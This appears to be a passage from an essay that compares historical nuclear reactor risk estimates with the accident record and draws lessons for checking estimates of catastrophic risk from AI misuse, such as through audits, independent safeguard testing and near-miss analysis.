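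The gap between the studies is smaller for cancers that appear years later. NRC ran the 1982 release through its new model and compared the result with its own most severe scenarios. Within 10 miles, the 1982 release gave a cancer risk 16 times higher at Peach Bottom and 33 times higher at Surry. Within 50 miles, the risk was 2.4 and 9 times higher. The smaller releases travel further and leave land lightly contaminated but habitable, so people return home and receive small doses for years. The gap is also smaller because scientists had come to think that a given dose causes more cancer than they had believed, so the older study understated the harm from each dose while overstating the release.

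### How often cores melt

When the *Washington Post* reported the Sandia study's highest death tolls in November 1982, the regulator answered with probabilities. NRC's *Description of Risk and Risk Extremes in Sandia Siting Study* (1982) sets out the chain for a typical plant:

```
large-scale core melt, per year                     1 in 10,000
large release, if the core melts                    1 in 10
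at least one early death, if there is a release     1 in 10
worst weather and population, if anyone dies        1 in 1,000

= 1 in a billion a year
```

Accidents have been more frequent than the first line implies. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju 2014) counts eight accidents with core damage at commercial reactors in 15,247 reactor-years, or about one per 1,900 reactor-years. The five most severe alone (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima) give a rate of about one per 3,000, three times the 1982 figure for a core melt.

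The manufacturers of three newer designs calculated rates between 1 in 1.4 million and 1 in 10 million. Raju found these rates practically impossible to reconcile with the record, even after allowing for rapid improvements in safety.

Such low figures come from multiplying the failure rates of backup systems as if the systems failed independently. Fukushima had 13 backup diesel generators, and the tsunami disabled 12 of them at once. If each had an independent 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, the chance of exactly 12 failing that year would be about 1 in 100 billion.

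Analysts at NRC have defended the calculations. In response to the criticism after Fukushima, Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, set the American plants' own figures beside estimates from the accident record:

| Source | Core damage per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| Calculations for US plants | 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000, average about 1 in 20,000 |
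| US record (one accident in about 3,840 reactor-years) | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,250 (90% range) |
| World record, several authors | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500 |

They object that a simple count treats all reactors as interchangeable. Calculated risks differ more than tenfold even among American plants, and operators have made many changes since the early accidents. The highest figure in the table, 1 in 500, also counts the three Fukushima meltdowns as independent, although one tsunami caused them all.

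These objections explain the American gap better than the worldwide one. In the mid-1990s, calculations put the average American plant's annual chance of an accident at about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, the chance of at least one accident in 3,840 reactor-years was roughly one in three, so Three Mile Island does not discredit the calculations. But if the same rate had applied worldwide, the chance of six or more accidents by 2012 would have been about 1 in 200, and there were six even if Fukushima counts as one. Either reactors elsewhere were much more dangerous, or the calculations leave out something important.

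The accident record is also an uncertain benchmark. Siu and colleagues cite counts ranging from 3 to 11 accidents, depending on what is treated as one. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* lists 10 up to the end of 2021, counting Fukushima as one. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear accidents, criticizes the International Atomic Energy Agency for not publishing a historical database of them. It also cites the chairman of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, who thought the industry was overconfident and often underreported the severity of accidents.

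Whether the 1982 analysis was too high or too low overall therefore depends on the harm. For early deaths, the overstated release matters far more than any plausible error in the frequency. For cancers within 50 miles of Peach Bottom, the overstated release made the risk estimate only 2.4 times too high, while the frequency appears, from the world's accident record, to have been about three times too low. These errors would roughly cancel if that record is a fair guide to an American plant, which Siu and colleagues would dispute.

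### Alarming in public, reassuring in the report

In 1982 NRC was also accused of misleading the public about the worst case. It replied that it had published similar extremes for years, including in twenty environmental statements, and called the figures in the news "pessimistically overstated". The worst case was indeed public, but NRC's reassurance rested mainly on the probabilities, and the accident record has since cast doubt on the first of those probabilities.

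Nuclear companies may have done the reverse, giving reassuring numbers in public while worrying more in private. Raju quotes a former chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission, who put the chance of an accident there at "1-in-infinity". Raju argues that the dispute over who should pay for accidents shows that the industry does not trust its own calculations. This is weak evidence, because a company could believe that the chance of a ruinous claim is one in a million and still refuse to take that risk.

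AI companies face a version of the same charge. Hubinger puts the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%, or about 1% a year if the risk is spread evenly. His employer, Anthropic, rated the catastrophic risk from its existing models as low or very low in its 2026 risk reports. Hubinger was giving his own view, and the two statements can both be right, since his also covers models that nobody has built yet. But then most of the risk must come later. If it is below 0.1% a year for the first five years, it has to average about 2% a year for the next five.

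So outsiders can watch whether a company's ratings rise as its models get stronger. A company that always warns about the next model and always clears the one it is about to sell would deserve suspicion. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which is evidence that it doesn't behave this way, though a single announcement is limited evidence.

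### Do the biases cancel?

Opposite errors cancel only if the combined error in each direction is about the same size, and nothing guarantees that. Suppose an estimate multiplies four factors, each equally likely to be five times too high or five times too low. Of the 16 possible combinations, six have two errors in each direction and give the right estimate. Eight give an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 25, and the other two are wrong by a factor of 625.

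The more hopeful argument is that rival institutions find each other's mistakes. The Rasmussen report, the first large American calculation of reactor risk, appeared in 1975, and by 1978 a critical review had led the NRC to say it did not regard the report's overall numbers as reliable. After Fukushima, critics' accident counts prompted an NRC commissioner to start a project, written up by Siu and colleagues, who concluded that such counts were too coarse for setting rules. But they conceded that a large gap between the counts and calculated risks should make analysts examine their methods. METR's reviews of Anthropic have done something similar for AI.

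Murray and colleagues tested this kind of checking on a small scale. They gave a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities to review, after secretly falsifying three of them and the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. However, the test had only one reviewer, and the errors were planted. An error that the whole field shares, such as the forecasters' optimism about novices in the laboratory trial, would be harder to spot.

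In all of these cases the critic examined the reasoning or compared it with evidence. Publishing a competing total does much less to correct an error. If one organisation's figure is ten times too high and its rival's is ten times too low, the average of the two is about five times too high. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale would be right, but only because the two errors are equal in this example, and a reader can't know that. The reader sees a hundredfold range and can easily pick the end that suits their politics. Each side also has a reason to skew its number if it expects the other to do so, and readers then take even an accurate figure for a bargaining position.

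The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety wrote in 1991 that a risk assessment should be realistic and that caution belongs in the decision. The committee warned that if both are cautious, "self-deception can result, or resources can be squandered".

### What would show the direction for AI

Murray and colleagues point out that numerical predictions are easier to test than words such as "significantly". If a model predicts that AI will multiply damage tenfold and yearly losses do not rise, somebody should review the model. But a total can pass this test by luck. In the invented example above, actual damage of $120 million would look like a good match for the predicted $200 million. Each factor needs its own evidence:

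| Factor | What to observe | Sign that the estimate is too high | Sign that it is too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Incident reports, arrests, accounts that AI companies ban for misuse | Few attempts, even where detection is good | More attempts than the estimate assumed |
| Model capability | Trials in which people attempt real tasks with current models | Fewer succeed than forecasters expected | More succeed than forecasters expected |
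| Safeguard failure | Attacks by independent testers, audits of whether filters were running | Testers rarely get through | Testers often get through, or filters were off |
| Harm | Insurance claims and reported losses | Average losses well below the estimate | Average losses above it |

Some of these observations tend to understate the risk. Counts of attackers miss the undetected ones, so a low count is weak evidence that the estimate is too high. Average losses depend on rare, very large attacks, so a few quiet years can make an accurate estimate look inflated. Trials and independent attacks on safeguards give more direct evidence, but they are expensive and soon out of date. Murray and colleagues found too few reports of incidents involving AI for a reliable statistical analysis.

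Waiting to see what happens is an almost useless way to test estimates of catastrophic risk. Righetti's two rates for a deliberate epidemic are 0.15% and about 1% a year. The chance of a decade without one is 98.5% at the lower rate and 90% at the higher, so such a decade would be only weak evidence for the lower rate. Ruling out 1% a year with 95% confidence would take about 300 years without a deliberate epidemic.

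Nuclear regulators have the same problem and partly get around it by studying near misses. The NRC runs a programme that estimates how likely real incidents at American plants were to end in core damage. For each known attempt, an AI version would record whether the person got past the filters, received a workable plan, obtained materials and carried out the first steps. If ten failed attempts all stopped at the filters, that would suggest that safeguards fail less often than assumed, but would leave open whether the model could have helped. If all ten got past the filters and stopped in the laboratory, that would suggest that safeguards fail more often than assumed, and that estimates of what attackers can do with a model's help are too high.
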